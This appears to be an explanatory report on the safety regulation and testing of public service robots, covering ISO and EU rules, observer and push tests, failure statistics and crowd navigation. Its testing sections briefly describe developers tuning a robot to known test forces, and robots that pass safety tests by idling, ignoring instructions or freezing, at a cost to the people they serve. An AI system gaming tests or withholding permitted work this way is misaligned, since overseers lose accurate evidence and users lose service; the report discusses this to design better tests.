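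ISO has since drafted a revision with a wider scope, covering service robots in both personal and commercial use. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, according to the dates printed on it. In June 2026, ISO still listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), gives 22 March 2026 as the publication date but "not published" as the status, so the date was apparently a target. The 2014 edition remains current until the revision is published.

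The 2024 draft comes closest to predictability under the headings "Autonomous decisions and actions" and "Awareness of robots by humans". Under each, ISO lists inherently safe design, protective measures, information for use, and verification and validation. Verification and validation means that manufacturers are expected to show that their measures work, not only describe them. Mental stress also has its own heading, next to physical stress and posture.

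The draft also has counterparts to several rows of the guide robot's envelope. It has headings for stopping, speed control, force control, noise and limits on the robot's operating space, and an annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance. No heading refers to crowds, provocation or how easily an observer can tell where the robot is going. The general headings may cover some of this, but no clause is devoted to limiting how strongly a robot may respond to a shove.

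Under the draft revision, how reliable a safety function must be depends partly on whether people can avoid the harm. A manufacturer might therefore argue that people can more easily avoid a predictable robot, so its safety functions can be less reliable. Accepting this argument would be risky in public, where some people can't see the robot or aren't looking. Treating predictability as an additional protection would be more prudent.

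Some public robots fall outside the revision or between standards. The European version of the draft sets no requirements for robots that carry people or for service robots that take part in road traffic, which could affect a delivery robot crossing a street. ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that document excludes commercial floor-cleaning robots and the service robots that ISO 13482 covers.

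### The European Union's Machinery Regulation

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. In the European Union, the binding requirements will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Dealers may still sell products that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date.

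Annex III of the regulation states the safety requirements in general terms. Harmonised standards supply the detail, and if a manufacturer follows them, its product is presumed to comply. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has an annex that relates its clauses to the regulation, so it could eventually serve as a harmonised standard for service robots.

#### Responding to people and announcing actions

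Section 1.1.6 of Annex III comes closest to requiring predictability. Where relevant, machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with some autonomy must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", in words or through gestures, facial expressions or body movement. It must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

This requirement covers only "operators", whom the European Union defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A visitor who asks the guide robot to lead the way might count as operating it, but the hurrying adult and the running child do not, although they most need to know what it will do next. The regulation calls anyone in a danger zone an "exposed person", but section 1.1.6 doesn't require the robot to tell exposed persons what it plans to do.

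The duty to respond appropriately is broader because it refers to "people", but it appears in a section about reducing strain on the operator and gives no measure of "appropriately". A robot that shouted back at a rude customer would probably breach the duty, but it is unclear whether a robot that turned to follow everyone who waved would.

Section 1.3.7 gives bystanders more protection. It requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress from interaction with the machine, and to adapt these measures to people who, like bystanders, share a space with it without working with it. But stress is only one effect of an unpredictable robot, and people who have not noticed the robot do not feel it.

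#### Limits on self-evolving behaviour

Section 1.2.1 comes closer to defining a behaviour envelope. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

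The clause requires the manufacturer to define a task and a space, but not to define them narrowly. If a humanoid's defined task is "martial arts performance" and its movement space includes the front row of the audience, a kick into the front row is within both limits. Other requirements would still apply, such as the duty to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts. The clause is most useful for a robot like the guide robot, whose short list of actions gives "defined task" a precise meaning.

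The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in the shopping centre. Whether it covers a robot whose neural network stays fixed after delivery is less clear, even though a bystander would find both robots equally hard to predict. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to announce planned actions doesn't apply to a robot with a fixed network.

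The same section requires manufacturers to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. This data might have shown what caused the kick in Urumqi, if a safety system was involved. But it is kept only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives an injured bystander no right to see it.

#### Provocation and supervision

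Manufacturers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Union defines as unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. After years of field reports of people pushing and obstructing robots, a manufacturer could hardly claim that a teenager's shove was unforeseeable. Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. This requirement arguably covers attempts to talk a robot into dangerous behaviour, although the regulation does not mention spoken instructions.

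Together these provisions forbid a dangerous response to a provocation, but they don't require a small one. A robot that turned round, raised its voice and lectured the teenager for five minutes would be highly reactive, even though it might endanger nobody.

The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work inside an enclosed and protected zone or to have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The risk assessment may require both. For the guide robot, only the detection devices are realistic.

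Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to receive information from the robot remotely, and the robot must not operate while this function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its surroundings directly or indirectly. An employee two floors up would therefore need a camera view. Limiting the supervisor to these actions suits both predictability and low reactivity, because remote staff cannot use the supervisory function to trigger an unusual movement.

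Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or reduce risks through design, then add protective measures, and finally inform users about the risks that remain. They therefore can't use a turn signal as a substitute for lowering a robot's speed where that is possible.

#### Rules on artificial intelligence

Much of the guide robot's unpredictability comes from its learned models, which the European Union regulates under a separate law, the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act so that its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

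This matters for predictability because the amending regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Robots sold in the first year and a half of the Machinery Regulation may therefore not have to meet those requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, stresses that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not to remove them, and that the existing safety requirements apply in the meantime. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

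The amendment also clarifies that an AI system used only for assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer has a good argument that a language model is not a safety component if the model can only choose a shop from a list and a separate monitor controls the robot's speed, but not if the model drives the wheels directly. The Machinery Regulation subjects self-evolving systems that perform safety functions to special assessment procedures. Both laws thus give manufacturers a reason to put a simple monitor outside the learned model, which is also the easiest design to check.

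Industry is not fully ready for the Machinery Regulation. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the Commission in January to postpone the provisions on protecting software against tampering and logging changes to safety software. They said the provisions were unclear and the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026. The amendments adopted in July did not change the regulation's starting date.

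### Robots that must balance

Machinery law mostly assumes that a stopped machine is a safe one. Annex III requires machinery to be stable enough to avoid falling or uncontrolled movements, which is very demanding for a humanoid. If the state of the art can't meet an objective, the European Union allows the manufacturer to come as close as possible instead. A humanoid's manufacturer might rely on this, though a regulator could reply that a wheeled base would have met the objective.

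The rules on stopping are more flexible. Normally a machine's power must go off once it has stopped, but this rule doesn't apply to the travel of mobile machinery. For other movements, the regulation permits an "operational stop" with the power on, as long as the machine monitors that it has stopped and stays stopped. An emergency stop may also trigger protective movements. These rules would therefore allow a humanoid to crouch before its motors lose power.

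ISO is drafting a dedicated standard for robots that balance on two legs, four legs or wheels, but it covers only workplaces. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage at which experts can still change much of it. A second part is planned on using such robots in particular applications. *Robotics*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a European version began on 2 March 2026.

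The draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments, for which it cites ISO 13482 as an example of a standard, and robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under human control. Both exclusions would apply to a remotely driven humanoid at a festival. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has headings for mechanical stability, instability in a collision and stability control, but these apply to service robots in general. No standard therefore deals specifically with a two-legged robot that has to step forward after a push while a child stands in front of it.

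### What no rule yet covers

Existing rules mainly limit physical danger. They require safe stopping, detection of people, limits on where a robot may go and protection against foreseeable misuse. They contain much less about how a robot behaves within those limits, although predictability and low reactivity depend mostly on that behaviour.

None of the provisions described here requires manufacturers to state who should be able to foresee the robot's actions, how far ahead, or how accurately. The duty to communicate plans is the closest, but it requires telling only the operator. A rule for bystanders might require that a given share of first-time visitors, including people who can't see a light or hear a tone, be able to tell a second in advance which way the robot will turn.

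Low reactivity has no legal measure either. The regulation addresses a robot's response when it creates a hazard, but not how large the response is relative to its trigger or whether it grows with repetition. It also doesn't rank staff, users and bystanders by their authority to instruct the robot, although it calls for steps against unauthorised use of a mobile machine's controls.

Software updates can also fall outside the rules. The European Union treats a digital change that the manufacturer did not plan as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. An update that made the guide robot pass people on the left instead of the right would probably not qualify, even though it would confuse people who were used to the robot's old behavior.

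The regulation also leaves gaps for robots at shows. It doesn't apply to "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks". A general-purpose humanoid hired for a show is probably not specific equipment, but one built as an attraction might be. Manufacturers may also display non-compliant machines at trade fairs and demonstrations, with a visible sign saying that they don't comply. The law then requires "adequate measures" to protect people, but doesn't specify a barrier or a minimum distance.

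An operator can fill some of these gaps by contract. The shopping centre could write the behaviour envelope and both temporal rules into its order, require the supplier to show after every update that the robot still meets them, and refuse a robot that fails. This would give the shopping centre a claim against the supplier, but a bystander, who is not a party to the contract, would generally still have to rely on the law.

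## Testing predictability and low reactivity

A shopping centre that orders a guide robot with a behaviour envelope has to check whether the delivered robot stays within that envelope. The robot's log records its speed, but not whether a stranger could predict its turns or what it would have done without a push. Testing these requires observers, controlled disturbances, objects that are hard to detect and time among the public.

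### Observer tests

In an observer test, people see the start of an action and predict what the robot will do next. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) ran one online with 210 people for *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, using videos of a four-legged Spot robot. Each person watched ten clips of about ten seconds, in which the robot met a pedestrian, turned or set off. After each clip, they chose the robot's next action from six options, such as turning left or letting the pedestrian go first. They also rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

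When the robot gave no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, roughly what random guessing would achieve. Leaning and limb movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and written ones to 88%. Confidence didn't always follow accuracy. People were right three times as often with body movements as with no signal, but their average confidence was lower (4.2 compared with 4.7), so a tester who recorded only confidence would have rated the movements worse than no signal.

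The study probably overstates how well displayed words work. Phrases such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly told participants the answer, the researchers enlarged the display in the videos, and no participant had to read it in a crowd. Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may make such signals look more effective than they are in person.

For the guide robot, testers could show people two-second clips that end one second before the robot turns, stops or sets off. The clips are short because a hurrying adult may only glance at the robot. Testers would record whether each person correctly predicts the robot's next move, how long the answer takes and how confident the person is. Confident wrong answers matter most because someone who makes that mistake may step into the robot's path. Only a person's first answer shows what a first-time visitor would predict.

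The pass mark depends on the number of observers. For an operator to be 95% confident that more than 80% of first-time visitors can predict the robot's next action, at least 87 out of 100 observers must predict it correctly, or 28 out of 30. A robot that scored 88 out of 100, like the written phrases, would just pass, and one that scored 82 would fail.

Each group of visitors needs its own score. Children can point to where they think the robot will go, from behind a barrier or on a screen, so that a wrong answer can't hurt them. People who can't see the robot have to hear it before they can predict where it will go. In *Sound Matters*, Agrawal, Wessels and colleagues (2024) found that people could hear a four-legged robot from farther away than a wheeled one, and that background noise shortened the distance for both. Suppose a blind visitor walks at 1.6 metres per second towards the guide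 robot, which is moving towards her at 1 metre per second. The gap closes at 2.6 metres per second, so if she needs two seconds to react, she has to hear the robot from at least 5.2 metres away. Testers should check whether visitors can hear it from that distance at the noise level of a busy Saturday.

Lights need testing too. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, one participant described an indicator as tiny, and colour-blind people with low vision had trouble telling the colours apart. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), people with mobility disabilities said they worried about getting trapped on a pavement with a robot, and some wanted a sign that it had detected their wheelchair. Testers can therefore ask wheelchair users whether they think the robot has detected them.

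Recruiting observers for every design change is expensive, but a model can rule out poor designs first. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), people saw part of a robot's plan and predicted the rest. A model calculated the chance that they would predict correctly, and its results correlated strongly with how often they were right (r = 0.87). Such models usually rely on assumptions about what people expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes collecting those expectations directly, by asking people to demonstrate the movement they would choose and recording when they interrupt or correct the robot.

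The main weakness of video tests is that watching a robot is different from walking towards one. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 2026) had 45 people walk up and down a hallway 2 metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. They compared five control programs and measured how abruptly people changed speed. People moved least smoothly when the program was designed to make the robot's destination obvious, and more smoothly when it showed on which side the robot would pass. A video test that measured only whether viewers could tell where the robot was heading could have favoured the program that made people move least smoothly.

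In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped participants move smoothly when they were distracted. An in-person test of the guide robot could therefore give some participants a task on their phones and measure how early they commit to one side.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes one thing and compares the robot's behaviour with a matched run without the change. To test the guide robot's response to pushes, testers could start every run from the same place, at the same speed and with a similar battery charge. They would push it with a force of 20, 40, 60 or 80 newtons for a fifth of a second and plot its highest speed over the next ten seconds against the force.

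Suppose the robot's highest speed is 0.5 metres per second after each of the three lighter pushes and 0.9 after the heaviest. The response jumps somewhere between 60 and 80 newtons. Testers can find the jump by trying 70 newtons and then halving the remaining gap each time. Five extra pushes narrow the gap to less than 1 newton. To check for escalation, they repeat one push ten times in quick succession and compare the last response with the first.

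A robot passes if it never exceeds half a metre per second or 65 decibels in the ten seconds after a push, and if its response to the tenth push is no faster, louder or closer to the person than its response to the first. Testers can also vary the loudness of a shout from 60 to 90 decibels, the distance of a wave, and how long a path stays blocked. They also need to include signs of danger, where a small response is a failure. For example, the robot should brake hard when a child-sized dummy on a sled approaches at 3 metres per second.

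*iGPC* (2026) gives an example of graded pushes for a humanoid standing near a handrail, with 512 matched trials in each band of push strength. With a controller that used only the legs, the robot fell in 18% of trials when the pushes changed its velocity by 2.0 to 2.5 metres per second, and in 40% when they changed it by 2.5 to 3.0. With a controller that could also grab the rail, it fell in 5% and 17%. In a shop, the nearest thing to grab may be a person, so testers would also have to record where the robot's hands went, as well as whether it fell.

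Reports of push tests are hard to compare unless they give the force, its duration and the robot's weight. *Bracing for Impact* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated humanoid that recovered from pushes of up to 100 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds. A 100-newton push of that length would change the velocity of a 60 kg robot by 0.33 metres per second, far less than the pushes in *iGPC* did.

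Testers can grade requests by how far their wording departs from the robot's training. *Colosseum V2* (2026) did this with the robot model π0.5. The model's success rate on a two-armed robot fell by 64% relative to normal when the instruction was a paraphrase, 72% when there was no instruction, 88% when the instruction was for another task, and 91% when it was random English words.

Testers have to check that each rewording still has only one meaning. Watts and Cui discarded eight of the 23 sets of phrases that showed significant differences for π0.5, because a word such as "bottle" could have referred to more than one object in the scene. They also ran every phrase on the same 50 arrangements of objects, so that the arrangements couldn't cause differences between phrases. A good score for wording is weak evidence that a model can handle changes in the camera image. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*,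 one model came second for robustness overall but fifth for paraphrased instructions.

Testing one disturbance at a time misses the effects of combinations. A push may be harmless on its own but dangerous on a wet floor while somebody is shouting. Five kinds of disturbance at four levels each take 20 tests to cover separately, but 1,024 to cover in every combination.

### Scenario and component tests

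Scenario tests recreate situations a robot is likely to meet. Intertek's *How Service Robots Are Tested Before They Meet the Public* (2026), by an engineer at the testing company, describes adults who stop suddenly in front of a robot, crouch like toddlers, take things from its tray as it moves and bump it from the side. If someone waves an arm dramatically, the robot should simply pause. The article gives no numbers or pass marks, so it shows which situations testers consider realistic but not how well robots handle them.

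Component tests examine one part, such as a sensor or an emergency stop. For their three-year benchmarking study, Memmesheimer and colleagues made test pieces that existing standards lacked:

| Test piece | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | 100 cm tall, 12 cm wide at the top, tapering to 4.5 cm at the floor | Dark, dull cloth or denim |
| Squatting five-year-old | Cylinder 50 cm tall and 30 cm wide | Dark, dull cloth or denim |
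| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm wide | Dark, dull cloth or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm wide | Chrome |

The park-cleaning robot's camera detected the test pieces in most cases but missed the grill leg, which was included because knocking over a grill could scatter hot embers. The researchers don't say how many trials they ran, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. The camera wasn't part of the robot's safety system, which relied on a bumper.

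The team drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 metres per second, its target speed for autonomous driving. Under remote control, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. A safety result for autonomous driving therefore doesn't cover remote control, and testers have to repeat collision tests in every mode.

The robot that swept the pedestrian underpass passed its three tests. Its laser scanner detected a black cylinder and other objects in time, its emergency stop worked, and it stopped at the edge of a staircase. The library robot stood still on its charger throughout, so there was little to test.

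Testers need to set the pass mark for a component test beforehand, such as requiring the robot to stop before it touches any test piece. The test misses anything that nobody thought to include. For example, a cylinder has no arms, so testing with one can't show whether the robot would detect a hand reaching over it. The benchmarking team acknowledges that it struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacle detection.

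### Field trials

Field trials put the robot among people who did not come to test it. The checklist by Liang and colleagues covers 48 topics to consider before, during and after such a trial. Researchers should test the robot in the laboratory and then at the site. Before testing it there, they should visit the site at the time of day when the robot will run. They should also try the Wi-Fi in several places and look for surfaces that may be difficult for the robot, such as tactile paving, gutters and stairs.

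Testers also need to keep emergency exits clear, decide who will look after the robot and what that person will do when it fails, and give the public a way to contact them. The checklist draws on its creators' experience and interviews with six other researchers, not on a comparison of incident rates. It helps testers prepare a trial but has no criteria for deciding when a robot has passed.

During the trial, observers count near misses, startled or evasive steps, staff interventions and complaints, each of which they must define in advance. A near miss could mean that the robot and a person would have touched within one second if neither had braked or turned. A second observer who doesn't know which software the robot is running can check the video.

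Hourly rates are useful for planning staffing, but they depend on how many people pass the robot. If observers count 12 evasive steps in 40 hours, the rate is 0.3 per hour. If the robot passed 4,800 people in that time, the rate per 1,000 encounters is 2.5, which is easier to compare with the rate from a quieter week. People dodge cleaning trolleys too, so a reasonable pass mark is that the robot causes no more evasive steps per 1,000 encounters than a member of staff pushing a trolley along the same corridor.

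A field trial can miss the people most affected by the robot, because they may avoid the corridor. People upset by the robot may also not know where to complain. In the benchmarking study, many pedestrians kept away from the sweeping robot, partly because of the marked area around it, and most people in the park kept their distance from the litter-collecting one. The results therefore provide little evidence about close encounters.

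### Questionnaires on perceived safety

Questionnaires measure what people feel and believe about a robot. Goyal and colleagues asked participants how competent the robot seemed, how much discomfort it caused and how much effort the task took. Participants also rated statements such as "The robot will bump into me in the future". Such answers can show that a robot frightens people even though it never touches them.

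People's questionnaire answers don't always match their behaviour. People in the hallway moved more smoothly when the robot signalled a fixed passing side than when it didn't signal its intentions, but they rated the two programs about the same. When Goyal and colleagues asked people how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, the answers didn't differ significantly between any of the programs. A tester who used only questionnaires would have missed these improvements.

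Trust ratings can also fail to show how predictable a robot is. In the Spot videos, the share of correct predictions ranged from 14% to 88%, but trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the kinds of signal. People may have judged the robot by its general appearance or by the absence of accidents. Questionnaires also reach only people who noticed the robot and agreed to answer. In the benchmarking study's field tests, only members of the expert panel, who already knew the robots, filled them in.

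### Counting rare failures

A robot can pass hundreds of trials and still be too dangerous. If each push has a probability p of causing a bad response, the chance of seeing none in n independent pushes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 pushes without a bad response, testers can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%. A single bad response among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pushes without a bad response, or 500 hours of testing at one push per minute.

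The difference matters for a large fleet. Suppose an operator has 100 robots and each is pushed five times a day. If 1% of pushes caused a bad response, there would be five bad responses a day, compared with one every 20 days at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Testers also have to decide on the number of trials beforehand and report every attempt. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 pushes without a failure. If the supplier runs the whole test ten times without fixing anything, the chance that at least one run shows no failures is about 40%.

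*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that lets testers check the results after every trial. An imaginary gambler bets against each possible failure rate, and the method rules out a rate at 95% confidence once the gambler's wealth grows twentyfold. Simulators help set the size of the bets, but only real trials count as evidence, so a poor simulator can make the result less precise but not invalid. In the paper's experiments, the method narrowed the range of plausible values by about 52% compared with existing methods, and by 32% with 30 or fewer trials.

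Even this method needs many trials to prove a very low failure rate. When it tests a failure rate of p, one faultless trial can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1/(1 − p). Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 faultless trials, however good the simulators are.

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the robot will meet. Suppose testers push the guide robot 300 times from the front, but 5% of real pushes come from behind while it is turning. If a fifth of those cause a bad response, the overall failure rate is at least 1%, and the test cannot reveal these failures.

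Conditions in a public deployment can easily differ from those in testing. Liang and colleagues describe a robot whose motor overheated several hours into a deployment because more people came than expected and the robot had to move more. Nobody had tested it in a place with so many people. On a rainy day at the same site, people stood waiting for the rain to stop instead of walking through, which a trial held only on dry days would have missed.

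### Simulation, worst-case search and formal verification

A simulator can run 30,000 pushes overnight, but they are only as realistic as its model of the floor, the robot and the people. *Colosseum V2* compared simulated and real success rates on five tasks. The simulation roughly predicted which changes would lower the success rate, but not the exact rates. Simulation is therefore better for choosing which pushes to test on the real robot than for certifying a failure rate.

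Worst-case search looks for failures deliberately. A program tries many pushes, keeps those that cause the largest responses, varies them and tries again. Watts and Cui did something similar with words. They had a language model propose promising sets of phrases based on earlier results, then tested the phrases in repeated simulated trials. They found that "switch on the hot plate" almost always failed. A search like this shows that a failure is possible but not how often visitors would cause it, because the worst phrase may be one that nobody uses.

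Formal verification proves that a design can't break a rule under stated assumptions. For example, it can check every possible change between the guide robot's six states, or prove that the speed monitor never passes on a command above its limit, whatever the learned policy outputs. A proof can replace trials for that one rule. But a proof that the robot always stops for obstacles would assume that its sensors detect them, and the sensors could miss a chrome pipe.

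These methods work best together. Engineers can prove the simple limits, use simulation to search for the worst disturbances, repeat those on the real robot and then sample ordinary conditions at random. If the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one, they have to correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

### Novelty, adaptation and updates

People's behaviour around a robot changes as they get used to it. In the first week, shoppers may stop to watch it or keep well away. A month later they may walk closer and look at it less, so a low rate of near misses in the first week may not last. Some teenagers may lose interest in pushing it, and others may learn what makes it stop. Field observers should therefore report results week by week for at least two months, and count regular visitors separately from newcomers where they can.

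Laboratory participants also get used to a robot. In the hallway study, each person met the robot about six times under each of five programs, or roughly 30 times in all. Goyal and colleagues varied the order of the programs so that familiarity wouldn't favour one of them, but in most encounters the participant had already met the robot.

If developers know that testers will push the robot with exactly 20, 40, 60 and 80 newtons, they may tune it to those forces without improving its response to others. Testers can prevent this by choosing some forces, phrases and positions at random and keeping them secret until the test.

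A software update can make earlier results worthless, since the 300 faultless pushes were recorded with software that the robot no longer runs. In the benchmarking study, the team ended its safety tests after the controlled phase because the robots had not changed, but it also reports that they were continuously developed and that it didn't systematically record software versions. Readers therefore can't confirm from the published study that the robots in the later public tests ran the software that had passed.

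Testers should record the version numbers of the software, the learned models and the map with every result. After an update, they can first replay recorded trips and requests through the old and new versions and look for anything that used to work and now fails. If the robot has a new voice, they need to repeat the rewording tests and the observer tests. If it has a new driving policy, they need to repeat all the tests, because engineers can't tell in advance which responses have changed. The operator can then update one robot and watch it for a week before updating the rest.

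### Robots that pass by doing nothing

A guide robot that never leaves its charger would pass most safety tests and satisfy the two temporal-logic rules, so testers should report a task score with every safety score.

A robot that ignores language can also seem robust to rewording. In *Colosseum V2*, rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of a model called ACT by less than 1% on average, and the paper suggests that ACT may have ignored the instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that several models tended to ignore language, although changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%.

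Testers can detect a robot that ignores what people say by including requests that should change its behaviour. If a visitor says "pharmacy" on one trip and "bookshop" on the next, the robot should go to different places. A robot that goes to the pharmacy both times has zero reactivity to language and fails the test.

Caution around people can also lower the task score. In the Munich park, the litter-collecting robot picked up 16 of the 23 items that testers had put out on a lawn where people were present. It missed most of the others because it steered around people. On a gravel area without disturbances, it collected all 15 items. Avoiding people doesn't explain the whole gap, because the surfaces differed and some bottle caps had become stuck in the grass. A tester who measured only safety would not have noticed the litter the robot left behind.

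Testers should report the two scores separately. If they averaged them, a perfect score for guiding visitors could make up for hitting some of them. Memmesheimer and colleagues likewise treat safety as a requirement that good results in other categories can't offset.

### A test plan for the guide robot

This plan combines the tests above for the 60 kg guide robot. The numbers are examples for an operator to adjust, and the robot has to meet both marks in every row.

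| Test | Procedure | Safety mark | Task mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site check | Work through the checklist on a busy Saturday and drive the whole route with staff beside the robot | Exits stay clear and staff can stop the robot anywhere | The robot reaches all 80 shops |
| Components | Place the child, pole and chrome test pieces in its path 60 times each, in autonomous and staff-driven modes | It stops before contact every time | It stops for no reason on at most 1 in 20 empty runs |
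| Observers | Show one short clip each to 100 adults new to the robot and 30 children, and run in-person tests with 30 people with impaired sight and 30 with impaired hearing | 87 of the 100 adults and 28 of each group of 30 foresee the next action | The robot completes every trip used in the test |
| Graded disturbances | Push, wave, shout, block and reword requests at four or more levels, with ten repeats | No escalation, and no more than 0.5 m/s or 65 decibels for ten seconds afterwards | It resumes guiding within ten seconds of a single light push and picks the right shop for 95% of reworded requests |
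| Random pushes | Push it 300 times, with force, direction, place and time of day chosen at random | No bad response | It completes 90% of trips with a single push |
| Field trial | Observe it for 100 hours over eight weeks, including evenings and Saturdays | No injuries, and no more near misses or evasive steps per 1,000 encounters than a staff trolley | It brings 90% of visitors to the right shop, with less than one staff intervention per ten hours |

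The tests are ordered so that each one protects the people in the next. The robot should not meet volunteers until it has passed the component tests, or the public until it has passed the 300-push test. Staff accompany it for the first two weeks of the field trial and end the trial at once if it injures someone or leaves its behaviour envelope.

A robot that passes may still respond badly to up to about 1% of pushes like those in the test. The operator can collect more evidence by logging every push in service and checking what the robot did next. If each robot is typically pushed five times a day, one robot would take more than 16 years to collect 30,000 pushes, while 100 robots running the same software would take two months.

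## What restraint costs in usefulness

A guide robot could pass every test in this plan and still be slow, get in people's way or fail to help when it should. Restraint causes some of these failures, because a robot that waits whenever it is unsure will sometimes wait when it should act.

The drawbacks of restraint fall on different people. The user gets slower service. If a robot pauses four times for ten seconds each on a two-minute trip to the pharmacy, the trip takes a third longer. A robot that stops in a passage can block the people behind it. The robot speaks only to people who stop in front of it, so it doesn't help a visitor who looks lost but doesn't approach. People may also find a robot that behaves the same way every time dull, and ignore it. When a robot aborts a task, staff have to rescue it and passers-by have to walk around it.

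One determined person can make the delays much longer. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports on Carolyn Marvin, who objects to delivery robots and estimates that she typically holds one up for 10 to 15 minutes. Pennsylvania law requires the robots to give way to pedestrians. On the day of her arrest, she stood in a robot's path until somebody called the police, which also took up officers' time.

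### Why robots freeze in crowds

Trautman and Krause (2010) describe in *Unfreezing the Robot* how a robot can freeze in a crowd. Once the crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They argue that inaccurate predictions of where each person will go contribute little to the problem.

That is surprising, because uncertainty looks like the obvious cause. A planner might predict a walker's sideways speed with a typical error of 0.3 metres per second. To be about 95% sure of avoiding the walker, it would have to keep clear of a strip 1.2 metres wide after one second and 3.6 metres wide after three, so a single person would seem to fill nearly all of a corridor 4 metres wide.

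Better predictions would shrink the strip, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going. His example is people walking shoulder to shoulder. If three people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced down a corridor 3 metres wide, the gaps between them are about 38 centimetres, and the robot needs 70. A planner that treats people as independent moving obstacles finds no way through, because it assumes that they will keep to these paths whatever the robot does. In reality they would make room as the robot approached, and none would have to move more than 22 centimetres.

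Trautman's solution is to predict everybody's path jointly, including the robot's. His method starts with a Gaussian process for each person, which is a probability distribution over whole paths, based on where the person has been so far. It then multiplies these distributions by a term ψ that makes near-collisions unlikely:

p(all paths | observations) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × … × p(person n's path)

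For every pair and every moment, ψ contains the factor

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α = 0.99 and 2h² = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.34 at a distance of 20 centimetres and 0.98 at 2 metres. Multiplied over ten moments, it falls to about 0.00002 at 20 centimetres but only to 0.83 at 2 metres. Under the model, two people are therefore very unlikely to stay 20 centimetres apart for long, and much more likely to both shift.

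The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, then observes the crowd again and recalculates. In the corridor, the planner can now find a combination in which the three people move slightly apart and the robot passes between them, because that combination can now score well.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a robot with a sun hat and a tablet for a face completed 488 runs of 6 metres each. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. Those runs counted as unsafe.

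| How the robot chose its path | Unsafe runs | In dense crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting each person separately | 63% of 126 | Unsafe in over 90% of runs at about 0.8 people per square metre |
| Allowing for mutual adjustment | 28% of 89 | Unsafe in 4 of 5 runs at about the same density |
| Allowing for mutual adjustment and people's likely destinations | 19% of 108 | Unsafe in 4 of 9 runs at about the same density |
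| Driving straight ahead, and slowing or stopping for likely collisions | None | No progress above 0.55 people per square metre |
| Remote control by a person | None | Better than every program, but extremely hard above 0.8 |

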